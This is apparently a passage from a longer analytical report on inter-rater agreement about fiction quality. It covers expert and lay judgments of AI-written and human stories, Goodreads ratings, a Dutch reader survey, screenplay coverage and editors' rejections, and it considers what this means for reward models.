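| Character development | 61% | 14% | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Coherence | 92% | 37% | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Balance of scene and summary | 92% | 39% | 0.27 | 0.21 |

The experts judged these stories to differ widely in quality. A quarter had been selected for publication by the *New Yorker*, and the rest were written by models that are now several generations old. The experts ranked the *New Yorker* story first in its group 89% of the time, which raises the question of how much they agreed beyond preferring the professional stories.

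Suppose the experts agreed about nothing else. Each passes magazine stories at one rate, p, and machine stories at a lower rate, q, and within each kind their verdicts are unrelated. If m is the overall pass rate and a quarter of the stories come from the magazine, then

kappa = 0.25 × 0.75 × (p − q)² / (m(1 − m))

For the test of whether a story has more than one level of meaning, p is 0.889, q is 0.065 and m is 0.271, so kappa is 0.64. The actual value was 0.66. Across all fourteen tests, this imaginary panel's average kappa would be 0.34, compared with 0.41 for the real panel.

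Most of the measured agreement can therefore come from the difference between the two kinds of story. Among stories of the same kind, the same arithmetic gives a kappa of about 0.1. This estimate is based on 48 stories and hides some variation. For example, the experts agreed on originality of theme well beyond what the origin of the stories explains. But a reward model has to compare drafts by one system, so 0.1 may be a better guide than 0.41.

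Experts agree more on a story's total score than on individual tests. Two experts' totals for a story correlated at 0.69, which Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues take as support for using the tests as a set. Adding up the tests cancels some of the errors in individual answers, much as averaging over readers does. But the correlation also depends heavily on the mix of stories. The magazine stories passed 11.9 tests on average and the machine stories 3.1, so even experts who disagreed about the stories within each kind would have produced well-correlated totals.

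### Choosing between human and AI passages

A later study, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), removed much of that difference between human and machine text. In it, 28 writers from leading MFA programmes imitated well-known authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. AI models did the same task. Some worked from a prompt with sample passages, and others were versions of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) on one author's complete works.

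Readers then compared a human passage and an AI passage, shown side by side without labels. To judge quality, they chose the passage that was better written overall. To judge fidelity to the author's style, they also saw an original passage by that author and chose the closer imitation. Three of the MFA writers and about twenty college graduates without literary training judged each pair. No writer judged a pair that included their own work. The graduates were recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Fleiss' kappa was as follows.

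| AI passages | Question | MFA readers | Lay readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Fidelity to style | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Prompted | Overall quality | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned | Fidelity to style | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Fine-tuned | Overall quality | 0.67 | 0.12 |

This is strong evidence that trained readers agree more than lay readers about the same passages. The lay readers had to justify each choice in two or three sentences, and the researchers excluded people who rushed or used AI to write their reasons, so carelessness does not obviously explain the difference. Pay may have contributed to it, since the MFA readers earned $75 for ten comparisons of quality and the lay readers about $15 an hour.

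The kappa of 0.67 is the most impressive figure in the table because a shared preference for human or AI writing can't explain it. MFA readers as a group chose the fine-tuned AI's passage for quality only 58% of the time, yet they tended to pick the same winner in each pair. If the researchers coded every choice as "human" or "AI", this kappa means that two MFA readers made the same choice in about 84% of comparisons, while two lay readers did so in about 63%.

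Some of the rise in kappa from 0.41 to 0.67 comes from how kappa is calculated. MFA readers strongly preferred human passages to prompted ones, and kappa discounts agreement that a general preference would produce anyway. With the same coding, raw agreement rose only from about 77% to 84%. The 0.67 figure is also uncertain because the fine-tuned condition had only 90 pairs, with three MFA readers each.

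The MFA readers also had much in common. They came from a few American programmes and had all just attempted the same writing task. Their agreement may partly reflect a style that workshops teach. Editors, or novelists who never took such a course, might agree with the MFA readers less than the MFA readers agree with each other.

Lay readers as a group again disagreed with the experts, preferring the prompted AI passages to the human ones, while MFA readers thought the human passages much better written. The Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.62 for a panel of 19 lay readers with a single-reader kappa of 0.08, not far below the 0.68 for three MFA readers with a kappa of 0.41. Either panel could supply fairly stable training data for a reward model, but a model trained on the lay readers' judgments would score prompted AI prose higher than human prose, and one trained on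 the MFA readers' judgments would do the reverse.

### Older and newer figures

Much of the difference between the psychologists' high agreement and the lower agreement in recent studies comes from how the results are reported. The psychologists' alpha of 0.94 for eighth-graders' stories is "almost perfect" on the usual verbal scale, while a recent kappa of 0.41 is barely "moderate". But the 0.94 is the reliability of the panel's average rating, and the equivalent figure for one judge is 0.55.

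Yes-or-no answers account for most of what is left. A verdict of pass or fail throws away the difference between a narrow pass and a triumphant one, and this lowers agreement. If two readers' scores follow a normal distribution and correlate at r, and each reader passes the better half of the stories, their verdicts will have

kappa = (2/π) × arcsin(r)

If the expert judges of 2004 had given pass/fail verdicts, their correlation of r = 0.55 would correspond to a kappa of 0.37, slightly lower than that of the Torrance Test experts. This comparison offers little evidence that experts used to agree more.

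The studies also differ in other ways that make them harder to compare, and not all of these differences favour the older work. The eighth-graders' stories and the mixture of magazine and machine fiction both covered a very wide range of quality, which raises agreement. If the variance in quality among the stories in the 2004 study had been only a third as large, and the judges just as noisy, single-reader reliability would have fallen from 0.55 to 0.29. Competent submissions to a magazine might well vary that little.

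The older instructions also helped raise agreement, because judges who sort stories into piles or are told to use the full scale give similar spreads of scores. Any remaining differences in leniency between judges don't affect Cronbach's alpha, but they count as disagreement in Fleiss' kappa on a pass/fail test.

### Whether narrower questions help

There is only weak evidence that experts agree more when researchers ask about specific qualities of a story instead of asking "How good is this story?" In the Torrance Test, the experts agreed least about coherence and the balance between scene and summary, both of which writing courses teach explicitly. They agreed most about whether a story had an original theme and more than one level of meaning, which take a good deal of interpretation to judge. Crowdworkers also agreed poorly about coherence and logic.

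The ranking of the Torrance Test's fourteen questions by expert agreement may depend more on the stories than on the questions, and might be quite different with another set of stories. Experts could easily agree on questions that machine stories almost never passed, such as the one on levels of meaning. They had harder judgments to make on coherence, which machine stories passed 37% of the time.

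Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon provide a more direct comparison, since their readers judged the same kinds of passages on a narrow question, fidelity to style, and a broad one, quality. For prompted AI, MFA readers agreed more about fidelity (0.58) than about quality (0.41). For fine-tuned AI, they agreed more about quality (0.67) than about fidelity (0.54). Lay readers agreed little on either question, though slightly more about fidelity in both cases, perhaps because they had an original passage to compare with.

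A single broad question can also work well. The professional writers who gave student stories one overall creativity score, without any criteria, had a single-reader reliability of 0.57. Specific questions provide several answers from the same reader, and Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues recommend that one expert answer all fourteen for a given story. The total will be steadier than any one answer. But an expert with a personal liking for a story may rate it generously on every question, and adding up the answers does not remove that bias, which only more readers can do.

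## Ordinary readers rating novels

The crowdworkers and experts in the short-story studies read what researchers gave them, whereas people who rate novels on a website or in a survey have usually chosen the books themselves and read them for pleasure. Their ratings reflect everyday reading more closely, but are harder to interpret because each person has rated a different set of books and nobody knows how carefully they read.

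### Goodreads ratings

Rosenbusch and Korthals had far more readers than any of the story studies. They looked up random user numbers on Goodreads and collected up to twenty ratings from each account, excluding accounts with fewer than two. This gave them 566,121 ratings of 49,674 books by 67,012 readers, on a scale of one to five stars.

Their statistical model estimates how far each book's ratings tend to lie above or below the average, and does the same for each reader. Books and readers together explained about a third of the variance in ratings, leaving 66.19% unexplained. Before the analysis, the researchers had predicted that books would explain 5% to 9% of the variance, the range they had found for written jokes in an earlier study. Books explained only 3.53%.

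They repeated the analysis on several subsets of the ratings. The last two columns of the table below, calculated from their figures, give the book share after removing differences in readers' overall rating levels, and the number of readers needed for their average rating to reach a reliability of 0.8.

| Ratings included | Book share | Reader share | Book share without reader differences | Readers needed |
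|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.53% | 30.28% | 5.1% | 75 |
| Fiction only | 3.23% | 29.61% | 4.6% | 83 |
| Least-rated half of the books | 3.23% | 40.76% | 5.5% | 69 |
| Readers who varied their ratings | 4.30% | 23.14% | 5.6% | 67 |
| Readers who liked the genre | 3.86% | 22.63% | 5.0% | 76 |
| Experienced reviewers | 7.67% | 18.19% | 9.4% | 39 |

Readers who liked a genre agreed no more about its books than readers in general did. To test this, Rosenbusch and Korthals kept only ratings by people who had given at least two books of the same genre four or five stars. The book share rose slightly, but only because these readers differed less in how high they rated books overall. Without those differences, the book share is 5.0%, the same as for all readers.

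Experience made more difference. The book share was about twice as large for experienced reviewers, who had rated more than ten books and written more than five reviews. Practice may make their judgments more consistent, or they may be more likely to have finished the books. They may also pay more attention to what other people think. Goodreads shows a book's average rating on its page, so its users do not judge independently, and some of their agreement could come from reading each other's opinions.

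### Written reviews

Goodreads users do not have to prove they have read a book, and some probably rate books they have only skimmed or want to be seen reading. Rosenbusch and Korthals therefore also analysed 58,199 written reviews, which take more effort than clicking a star. They used a language model to classify each review as positive or negative, and assumed a continuous scale behind the two categories. On that scale, books explained 4.14% of the variance and reviewers 13.85%. The share explained by books is almost as low as for star ratings, so careless clicking is unlikely to be the main reason for the disagreement.

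They also checked whether people who review the same book mention the same things. GPT-4o marked whether each of 26,699 fiction reviews mentioned, for example, boredom, confusion, the characters or the author's style. The same person's review of a different book predicted these mentions better than another person's review of the same book. A review was about twice as likely to mention feeling addicted to the book if the same reviewer had said so about a different book, and about 1.5 times as likely if someone else had said so about the same book.

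Rosenbusch and Korthals suspect that readers apply entirely different criteria, but this evidence for it is weak. Some people discuss the characters in every review they write. This makes each person's reviews resemble one another, but it doesn't show that they disagree with anyone about a particular book. A reviewer who doesn't mention boredom may have been bored too. The factor of 1.5 suggests that readers notice some of the same things.

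Readers can also notice the same quality in a novel and value it differently. On one day in September 2024, Rosenbusch and Korthals found that almost all the latest reviews of Italo Calvino's *If on a Winter's Night a Traveler* called it confusing or at least challenging, though some of the reviewers enjoyed that.

### What the shares measure

Rosenbusch and Korthals conclude that a stranger's opinion of a book is useless to someone looking for an enjoyable read. They also defend "extreme perspectivism", the view that a book has no general quality, only a quality for each reader. Their figures support the first claim much better than the second.

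They emphasise that readers affect ratings 8.58 times as much as books do. But the reader share mostly measures how leniently each reader rates, which does not change how that reader ranks books. The ratio matters to a shopper who sees a stranger's four-star rating and doesn't know how generously that stranger rates, but it is very little evidence of whether tastes differ.

The remaining 66% includes both error and any differences in taste. Separating them would require repeat ratings, because a reader with unusual taste would give a book the same unusual rating again, but one caused by a passing mood or a careless click would not recur. Each reader rated each book only once. If most of the remainder were error, readers could have much the same taste and still produce these figures. Extreme perspectivism is true only if most of it is taste, which cannot be shown from this study.

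Readers also choose their books. People who expect to hate a romance seldom read one, so its ratings come mainly from people who like romances. In a large Dutch survey described in *The Riddle of Literary Quality* (van Dalen-Oskam, 2023), readers gave *Fifty Shades of Grey* an average of 2.1 out of 7 for literary quality, but gave each of its two sequels 2.6. Van Dalen-Oskam suspects that many who disliked the first book did not go on to the others. Such self-selection can make books look more equal than they would to randomly chosen readers. It can also hide disagreement, because the people who would have disliked a book never rate it. The overall effect of self-selection on the book share is therefore uncertain.

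Restriction of range has a more predictable effect. Rosenbusch and Korthals describe the books as professionally published, which means editors had already turned down the weakest manuscripts. Suppose the variance in quality were ten times as large among all the manuscripts that publishers receive. With the same readers and the same noise, the reliability of one reader would then be 35.3 / (35.3 + 66.2), or 0.35, instead of 0.05. The low figure for Goodreads is therefore compatible with readers agreeing quite well about which manuscripts are bad. Rosenbusch and Korthals similarly apply their advice about ignoring individual scores only to professionally published books.

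The book share includes anything that raises or lowers a book's ratings for everyone, such as the author's fame or a successful film. The part that comes from the text could therefore be smaller than 3.53%.

### How many readers a novel needs

Agreement of 5% is very low, but it can still produce a stable average. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the number of readers needed for a reliability of 0.8 is

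k = 4(1 − r) / r

where r is the reliability of one reader. With r = 0.0506, the share for all Goodreads ratings after removing leniency, k is about 75. For experienced reviewers r is 0.094, and 39 are enough.

These numbers assume a correction for each reader's leniency, which requires several ratings per reader. If different people rate each book and a website averages their stars, differences in leniency count as error. The reliability of one reader is then 0.035, and the average needs about 109 readers.

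It may help to put the same figures in terms of choices between two books. If scores follow a normal distribution, two readers or two panels whose scores correlate at r will prefer the same book with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

Two Goodreads users comparing two random books would agree about 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Two panels of 75 users each would agree about 80% of the time. Rosenbusch and Korthals say a single stranger's opinion is almost worthless as a guide. Readers do share a weak preference, though, and a large enough group can reveal it.

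The shared preference is what the group likes on average. A more precise average does little for a reader with unusual tastes, but Rosenbusch and Korthals point out that a system can still make good recommendations if it can learn what that reader enjoys.

### The Dutch reader survey

Star ratings combine everything a reader may have liked about a book. The survey that van Dalen-Oskam describes asked readers separately how good and how literary a novel was, and they agreed much more about how literary it was. The survey was part of a project she led to find out whether features of a novel's text explain its literary reputation.

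In 2013, 13,784 people completed the survey. It covered 401 recent novels, mostly those that Dutch bookshops had sold and libraries had lent most often, and 249 of them were translations. The survey showed only authors and titles. Respondents ticked every novel they had read, and the software picked up to seven at random for them to rate, though they could rate more. They rated each novel on two seven-point scales, one from "very bad" to "very good" and the other from "definitely not literary" to "highly literary". The researchers left "literary" undefined because they wanted to find out what readers meant by it.

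The respondents were not typical of the Dutch population. Of those who read at least one book a year, 72% were women. Most respondents had a higher education, and those who read fiction read an average of 28.5 books a year. They may have agreed with each other more than a random sample would, since they had read widely and had probably learned similar ideas at school about what literature is.

Van Cranenburgh and Bod (2017), in *A Data-Oriented Model of Literary Language*, describe the ratings of literary quality as a "reliable consensus". They left out 16 novels with fewer than 50 ratings. For 91% of the rest, the 95% confidence interval around the average rating was less than half a point wide.

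The averages are precise, but calling them a "consensus" is misleading, because a confidence interval narrows as more people rate a book, whether or not they agree. If half of 600 readers gave a novel 1 and the other half gave it 7, the interval would still be only 0.48 points wide. Just over 600 people rated *Eat, Pray, Love* by Elizabeth Gilbert, and their scores for literary quality varied widely. The most common score was 5, followed by 3, and the average was 3.51.

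Readers did agree about other novels. Most of the 483 people who rated Nicole Krauss's *Great House* gave it a 6 for literary quality, and most of the rest gave it a 5 or a 7. Van Cranenburgh and Bod found that confidence intervals were narrower for highly literary novels and took this as a sign of stronger agreement. But some of the narrowing results from the scale, because a novel can average 6.6 out of 7 only if nearly everyone gives it a high score, while it can average 4 even if readers disagree sharply.

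### Genre

Readers seem to have agreed mostly about genre. Van Dalen-Oskam grouped the novels mainly by their publishers' labels, which readers did not see in the survey, and reported the following averages.

| Genre (number of novels) | How good | How literary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance (41) | 5.27 | 2.95 | 2.32 |
| Suspense (186) | 5.66 | 3.94 | 1.72 |
| Other (27) | 5.59 | 4.07 | 1.52 |
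| Literary novel (147) | 5.81 | 5.44 | 0.37 |

Literary novels scored 2.5 points higher than romances for literary quality, but only about half a point higher for general quality. Sophie Kinsella's *I've Got Your Number* averaged 2.4 for literary quality and 5.5 for general quality. Readers evidently thought it was a good book in a genre they did not consider literature.

The genre averages also allow a rough estimate of agreement between single readers. For literary quality, their variance is 0.72, weighted by the number of novels in each genre. If different readers' scores for the same novel have a variance of about 2.06, as scores for the same fragment did in a smaller follow-up test, differences between genres alone would give a single reader's score a reliability of 0.72 / (0.72 + 2.06), or 0.26. About a dozen readers per novel would then produce a stable average. For general quality,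 the variance between genres is only 0.02.

Ratings of literary quality are therefore a poor substitute for ratings of how good a book is. Some respondents did not mean "literary" as praise. One explained that a book must be literature if it has no good story and gives no pleasure to read. The novels differed so little in general quality that van Dalen-Oskam thought too few were bad to show what separates good books from bad. The Goodreads books may also include too few bad ones to show this.

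In a later British survey, conducted between 2020 and 2022, readers also gave romances the lowest scores for literary quality and literary fiction the highest, with suspense in between (van Dalen-Oskam, Groes and colleagues, *Comparing Perceptions of Literary Quality*, 2023).

Some of this agreement probably comes from the writing itself. A computer model using only the novels' texts explained about 60% of the variance in their average literary ratings. Adding the genre, the author's gender and whether the novel was a translation raised this to 76%. Both percentages are for ratings averaged over many readers, so they do not show that a model could predict one person's rating as well. The 60% may include some prejudice against romance as well as a response to style, because a model can partly infer genre from the text: romances tend to have shorter sentences and a smaller vocabulary.

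### The author's gender

The ten novels that the Dutch readers rated most literary were all written by men, and the ten they rated least literary were all written by women. Nine of the bottom ten were romances and the other was *Fifty Shades of Grey*, so genre explains much of this contrast. But women's books also scored about half a point lower than men's within the literary category, as van Cranenburgh and Koolen (2020) report in *Results of a Single Blind Literary Taste Test*. There was no such gap among suspense novels.

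Female readers rated literary novels by men higher than those by women, and the gap was slightly wider than among male readers. *Reviewer Preferences and Gender Disparities in Aesthetic Judgments* (Lassen, Bizzoni and colleagues, 2022) found a much smaller difference in Danish newspaper reviews, where reviewers of both sexes gave male authors about 0.09 points more on a six-point scale. The first results of the British survey suggest less bias against women than in the Netherlands.

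A gap in ratings does not prove that readers are biased, since the books also differ. Corina Koolen, a member of the Dutch team, tested for bias with a single text. As van Dalen-Oskam recounts, Koolen asked a novelist to write a short passage and showed it to 600 people as part of a first novel. She told 200 of them that the author was a man and another 200 that the author was a woman, and gave the rest no information about the author. Koolen expected readers to find the passage less literary when they thought a woman had written it, but they did not.

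Koolen suggests that reputation may matter more than gender. A first-time author has no reputation, so the men and women in her experiment started equal, whereas in 2013 more of the established literary authors were men. Her experiment did not vary reputation, so this explanation is a plausible guess.

### Opinions about unread books

The Dutch survey provides more direct evidence about reputation, because respondents could also rate novels they had not read. For example, 4,310 people rated *Fifty Shades of Grey* without having read it. People who had not read the novels at the top of the literary ranking gave them roughly the same scores as people who had, and sometimes slightly higher ones. People who had not read the novels at the bottom usually gave them lower scores than readers did.

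People can therefore agree on how literary a novel is without reading it, and whatever they base their ratings on may also explain some of the agreement among readers. People who haven't read a novel seem to know less about how enjoyable it is. Readers of Tatiana de Rosnay's *Sarah's Key*, the novel that most respondents had read, gave it 4.7 for literary quality and 5.7 for general quality. People who had not read it gave it 4.0 and 4.4, a larger gap for general quality. They may have avoided the book because they expected to dislike it, which would also lower their scores.

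### Hiding the title and author

Van Cranenburgh and Koolen tried to remove the influence of reputation. They took a 250-word fragment from each of eight Dutch novels in the survey, reduced the main characters' names to initials, and withheld the title and author. Four of the novels had scored at least 5.5 for literary quality, and the other four between 3.5 and 5. They asked 48 people from their own social network to rate how literary each fragment was, on the same seven-point scale.

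| Novel | Genre | Average for the fragment | Rank among 401 in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortier, *Godenslaap* | Literary | 5.8 | 2 |
| Durlacher, *De held* | Literary | 4.9 | 56 |
| Dijkzeul, *Gouden bergen* | Suspense | 4.7 | 156 |
| Den Tex, *Wachtwoord* | Suspense | 4.6 | 147 |
| Smit, *Vloed* | Literary | 4.3 | 103 |
| Van der Heijden, *Tonio* | Literary | 4.3 | 7 |
| Dorrestein, *De stiefmoeder* | Literary | 4.0 | 64 |
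| Appel, *Van twee kanten* | Suspense | 3.4 | 184 |

Two suspense novels overtook three literary ones, including *Tonio*, which had ranked among the ten most literary novels in the survey. The gap between male and female authors also shrank. These changes would be expected if readers normally mark down suspense novels and women's books because of what they know about them.

Van Cranenburgh and Koolen nevertheless see moderate to strong agreement with the survey, because most of the 48 readers' rankings of the fragments correlated with the survey's at more than 0.4. With only eight items, a random order would reach 0.4 about one time in six, so luck is unlikely to explain why most readers did. However, the agreement depends heavily on two novels: *Godenslaap*, which comes first in both the table and the survey, and *Van twee kanten*, which comes last in both. The table's order correlates with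 the survey's at about 0.45, but without those two novels the correlation is slightly negative.

The readers also disagreed with one another. Single-reader reliability, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, is about 0.18 if differences in leniency count as disagreement. This is lower than the 0.26 estimated for the full survey, as expected if reputation helps readers agree. But eight fragments are far too few for a precise figure, and the researchers' exclusion of the least literary novels would lower agreement whether or not reputation has an effect.

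The test and the survey differed in more than what readers knew about the author. In the survey, people remembered a whole novel, with its plot and characters, while in the test they saw about a page. Dijkzeul's novel may have done better in the test because a short fragment hides the plot, which one reviewer had found predictable. The choice of fragment also mattered. In the one from Dorrestein's novel, a woman watching some children suddenly thinks of herself as "Mrs Pacman". One reader quoted the line to justify a 6 and another to justify a 1. Several people marked down Den Tex's fragment because it mentioned football, which they might have accepted in a novel they knew to be literary.

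Van Cranenburgh and Koolen propose a better experiment, in which one group would see the fragments with the authors' names and another would see them without the names. Any difference in the ratings would come from the names alone.

Van Cranenburgh and Koolen also compared their readers with two computer models trained on the survey's ratings. For six of the eight novels, the models came closer to the survey's averages than the 48 people did. Neither the readers nor the models had the author or title, but the models had longer extracts and had learned from the survey what its respondents considered literary. The researchers warn that the models may have picked up signs of genre and gender in the text. If so, hiding the author's name from a reward model would not stop it from learning readers' prejudices, because the prose can contain enough clues to reproduce them.

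## Editors and script readers judging manuscripts

Editors had already accepted nearly all the novels on Goodreads and in the Dutch survey. It is hard to tell whether a second editor would have chosen the same ones, because there are few published measurements of how consistently fiction editors judge manuscripts. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, looked for published measurements of human agreement on 1,270 criteria for judging texts. For criteria about pitching creative writing and fitting it to a market, the closest study they cite is about reviewers of scientific manuscripts.

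To calculate an agreement coefficient, a researcher needs two editors to read the same submissions and record their verdicts independently. A magazine's ordinary records may not include two verdicts on each story. If a first reader rejects most stories and passes the rest to an editor, nobody learns how many of the rejected stories the editor would have wanted.

Amazing Stories' *Playing the Short Game*, a guide to selling short fiction, describes a workshop exercise in which each writer brings three unsold stories. Everyone reads from the whole pile under a time limit and picks stories for an anthology of their own. When the group discusses a story, each person says only where they stopped reading it. One could calculate a kappa for the readers' agreement from a record of the picks, but it would be rough because the anthologies have different themes and people who answer aloud in turn can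 influence each other. The guide gives no counts of the picks.

### Screenplay readers

Professional screenplay readers are the closest case that has been measured. Producers, studios and competitions use them to decide which scripts deserve attention. The Black List, a company founded by Franklin Leonard, sells such readings. According to MovieMaker, a writer pays $100 for an evaluation with scores from 1 to 10, and the site promotes any script that gets an 8 or higher.

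In February 2026 Leonard published a post on how consistent the Black List's evaluations are. Spangher and colleagues cite it for an ICC of 0.29 to 0.37 and note that it is not peer reviewed. They don't give the number of scripts, the number of readers per script or the reason for the range, so it is hard to know how much to trust the figure.

The figure is probably for a single reader, because Spangher and colleagues usually mark coefficients that come from averaged ratings, and they did not mark this one. In that case, a script would need seven to ten readers for their average rating to reach a reliability of 0.8. If the figure is instead for the average of two readers, one reader's reliability would be only 0.17 to 0.23.

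Even on the more generous interpretation, script readers agree much less than the professional writers who rated student stories, whose single-reader reliability was 0.57. The difference may have little to do with skill. Those writers all scored the same 205 stories, and their figure excludes differences in leniency. Script readers on a commercial site see different selections of scripts, and differences in leniency may lower their ICC. Screenwriters may also revise a script between evaluations, so that two readers judge different drafts. A screenplay is also a plan for a film, so readers may be judging whether anyone would make it as well as how good the story is.

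Leniency matters a lot when a site uses a fixed cutoff. In Stage 32's *A Reader's Notes On Script Scoring*, a script reader describes colleagues who dislike everything and give only scores from 3 to 6. Such a reader would not give an 8 even to the script they thought was the best of the year. The same writer once received a report that called a script one of the best and funniest its reader had seen in months, but scored it with "a bunch of 3s and 5s out of 10".

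### What goes into a script reader's verdict

Follows's *Judging Screenplays by Their Coverage* analysed 12,309 unproduced feature scripts that writers had submitted to competitions or for paid reports. Professional readers gave each script an overall score and separate scores for qualities such as plot and voice. After adjusting for harsh and generous readers, Follows calculated how strongly each quality's score correlated with the overall score. The correlations were strongest for characterisation, plot and style, and among the weakest for formatting, originality and the hook (the idea that sells the script).

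These correlations do not prove that good characters cause a high overall score, since a reader who enjoys a script may give it higher marks on everything. They do suggest that how much readers agree on one quality may tell us little about how much they agree on the whole script. The experts in the Torrance Test agreed more about original themes than about almost anything else, yet originality seems only weakly related to a script reader's overall verdict.

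Follows also compared the scores with features a computer can measure, and these results are better evidence of shared taste. Dramas with strongly negative language averaged 5.85 out of 10, while those with strongly positive language averaged 4.68. Scores dropped steeply for scripts much shorter than 90 pages or longer than 130. Scripts written in Final Draft, a paid program, averaged 5.3, while those written in Celtx, which is free, averaged 4.7. Follows suspects that more beginners use the free program. Differences like these would be very unlikely in so large a sample if readers' scores reflected only error and private taste.

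Readers may still agree only slightly, since averaging thousands of scripts reveals even a weak tendency. Some of their agreement may also come from habit. Readers who have learned that a feature script runs to about two hours could all mark down a long one without agreeing about the story.

### Agreement when almost everything is rejected

Most editors simply accept or reject a story, and they reject nearly all of them. Amazing Stories puts the submissions for one issue of a leading magazine at 600 to 800. A magazine that prints seven stories out of 700 rejects 99%. Two editors who each accepted 1% of the stories at random would agree on about 98% of them (0.99² + 0.01²).

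More generally, suppose each editor accepts a share p of the stories, and a fraction s of the stories that one editor accepts are also accepted by the other. Then

percent agreement = 1 − 2p(1 − s)

If two editors each accepted 1% of the same stories but never chose the same one, they would still agree on 98% of the stories. If half of their choices were the same, which would be impressive, they would agree on only slightly more, 99%.

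The table below shows the effect for two readers whose underlying scores correlate at 0.33, the middle of the range for screenplays. Its figures hold if the scores are normally distributed and both readers accept the same share of manuscripts.

| Share accepted | Agreement by chance | Actual agreement | Kappa | One reader's choices that the other also accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 61% | 0.21 | 61% |
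| 10% | 82% | 85% | 0.15 | 23% |
| 1% | 98.0% | 98.1% | 0.05 | 6% |

The readers judge equally well in every row, but as they become more selective, percent agreement rises and kappa falls. Neither number can therefore be compared between a magazine that accepts 1% of its submissions and a competition that passes half its entries to the next round.

At an acceptance rate of 1%, the second reader would reject about 94% of the stories that the first accepted. The first reader's approval raises a story's chance of acceptance by the second from 1% to 6%, but a rejection barely changes it. A developer who trained a reward model on one editor's decisions would label as failures about 94% of the stories that an equally good second editor would have bought.

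Real editors would probably overlap even less, because they don't choose on quality alone. Amazing Stories gives the example of an editor who has already bought a story about a zombie possum and can't use another, however good it is. An editor planning a dark issue may turn down a cheerful story that a different magazine would take, though both editors could think equally well of it.

### Prizewinning fiction sent out again

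Several people have sent editors celebrated fiction in disguise. Time's *Books* describes the best-known case. Chuck Ross, a freelance writer in Los Angeles, wanted to show that unknown novelists have almost no chance with an unsolicited manuscript. In 1975 he sent four publishers 21 pages of *Steps*, the Jerzy Kosinski novel that had won the National Book Award in 1969. All four rejected it. Kosinski suggested offering the whole book next time, and in 1977 Ross submitted a retyped copy with no title and an invented author, Erik Demos.

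All 14 publishers and 13 literary agents turned down Kosinski's *Steps*, and none recognised it. Random House, which had published the novel nine years earlier, sent a form letter. Houghton Mifflin, the publisher of three Kosinski novels, compared the style to Kosinski's but rejected the book.

In 2006 *The Sunday Times* tried something similar in Britain with the opening chapters of two Booker Prize winners from the 1970s, V. S. Naipaul's *In a Free State* and Stanley Middleton's *Holiday*. Quill and Quire's *Booker Prize-winning novels rejected* reports 21 replies from publishers and agents, 20 of them rejections. It does not give the number of submissions, so others may not have replied. The London Review of Books instead reports that the chapters went to 20 literary agents.

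In *The New Yorker Rejects Itself*, Cameron (2020) submitted a story that *The New Yorker* had published back to the magazine, which rejected it. He begins with the deliberately naive argument that if *The New Yorker* can have any story it wants, editors at every lesser magazine should want the stories it prints. That would follow only if all editors ranked stories in much the same order and wanted the same kinds of story.

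The 27 publishers and agents who rejected *Steps* all agreed with each other, although people often take such hoaxes as proof that editors can't recognise good writing. The publishers and agents disagreed with the jury that gave it the prize, and Random House disagreed with its own earlier decision. The unanimous rejections don't show that these readers are reliable either. With one manuscript and 27 identical verdicts, observed agreement and chance agreement are both 1, so kappa is 0/0, which is undefined.

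The unanimous rejection is also unsurprising. If each publisher and agent accepts 1% of submissions, all 27 will reject an ordinary manuscript about 76% of the time (0.99²⁷). If each saw enough merit in *Steps* to be five times as likely to accept it, all 27 would still reject it a quarter of the time. Ross's result therefore doesn't show whether editors ignore quality or respond to it strongly but have room for very few books.

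Published books have usually been submitted more than once. According to the London Review of Books, William Golding submitted *Lord of the Flies* 22 times, and a publisher declined an early version of *Pride and Prejudice* by return of post. A persistent writer needs only one editor to accept a book, so most editors may have rejected a now-famous novel had they seen it when it was first submitted.

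### Whether anyone read the manuscripts

Some of the rejections were not judgments of the text. Time quotes or describes eight of the replies to Ross. One agent had no time to read unsolicited fiction, and another agent's office had no record of receiving the manuscript. Random House sent a form letter, so it is unclear whether anyone there opened the manuscript. The other five replies commented on the writing, although the editor at William Morrow commented only on the opening, and favorably.

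Three of those five made related complaints about *Steps*, which Time calls an experimental novel. Houghton Mifflin found it episodic and thought it did not add up to a satisfactory whole. One agent called it too fragmented and dreamlike to be a good commercial bet, and another said it lacked dramatic tension. They all seem to have noticed the same quality, which the prize jury may also have noticed but admired, just as some Goodreads reviewers enjoyed Calvino's confusing novel. The first agent was also answering a different question from the jury's, because a book that deserves a prize can still be a poor investment.

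The evidence is even weaker when editors read only part of a manuscript. *The Sunday Times* sent only first chapters, which can't show how a novel develops, and an editor with hundreds of submissions may not finish even those. *Amazing Stories* warns writers that an editor who isn't interested by the end of the first page will usually move on to the next story. If two editors both stop there, they have agreed only about the opening, not the whole story.

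A text's age can also affect how editors judge it. In another hoax, David Lassman, director of the Jane Austen Festival in Bath, sent 18 British publishers and agents opening chapters and plot summaries of Austen's novels with the titles and names changed, and received form rejections. The London Review of Books points out that publishers send polite form letters to people they take for cranks, so a letter that doesn't mention Austen doesn't prove that the sender failed to recognise her. It adds that a modern reader who thought the author was alive might reasonably dismiss the opening of *Sanditon*, written in 1817, as someone trying too hard to sound like Austen. *Steps* was only nine years old when Ross sent it out, so the objection about age is weaker in his case.

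The disguise also removed the author's reputation. Editors who knew a manuscript was by Kosinski would have had reasons to read it carefully and to expect it to sell. Amazing Stories describes magazines that keep separate piles for famous authors, writers with professional credits and everyone else. Erik Demos belonged in the last group. His rejection may show that a well-known name helps a book, but Ross did not send the same editors a copy under Kosinski's name, so the size of that effect is unknown.

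Hoaxers also have some reason to want rejection. Lassman had not found a publisher for his own thriller, and Ross had set out to prove a point. If an editor had made an offer for a disguised classic, it would have spoiled the story, and the hoax might never have reached a newspaper.

A better experiment would mix disguised prizewinners with unpublished manuscripts of the same length and period. Editors would agree beforehand to read them all, and would rank or score them instead of accepting one or two. The researchers could then calculate how much the editors agreed with each other and, separately, whether they preferred the prizewinners.

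## Critics and prize juries

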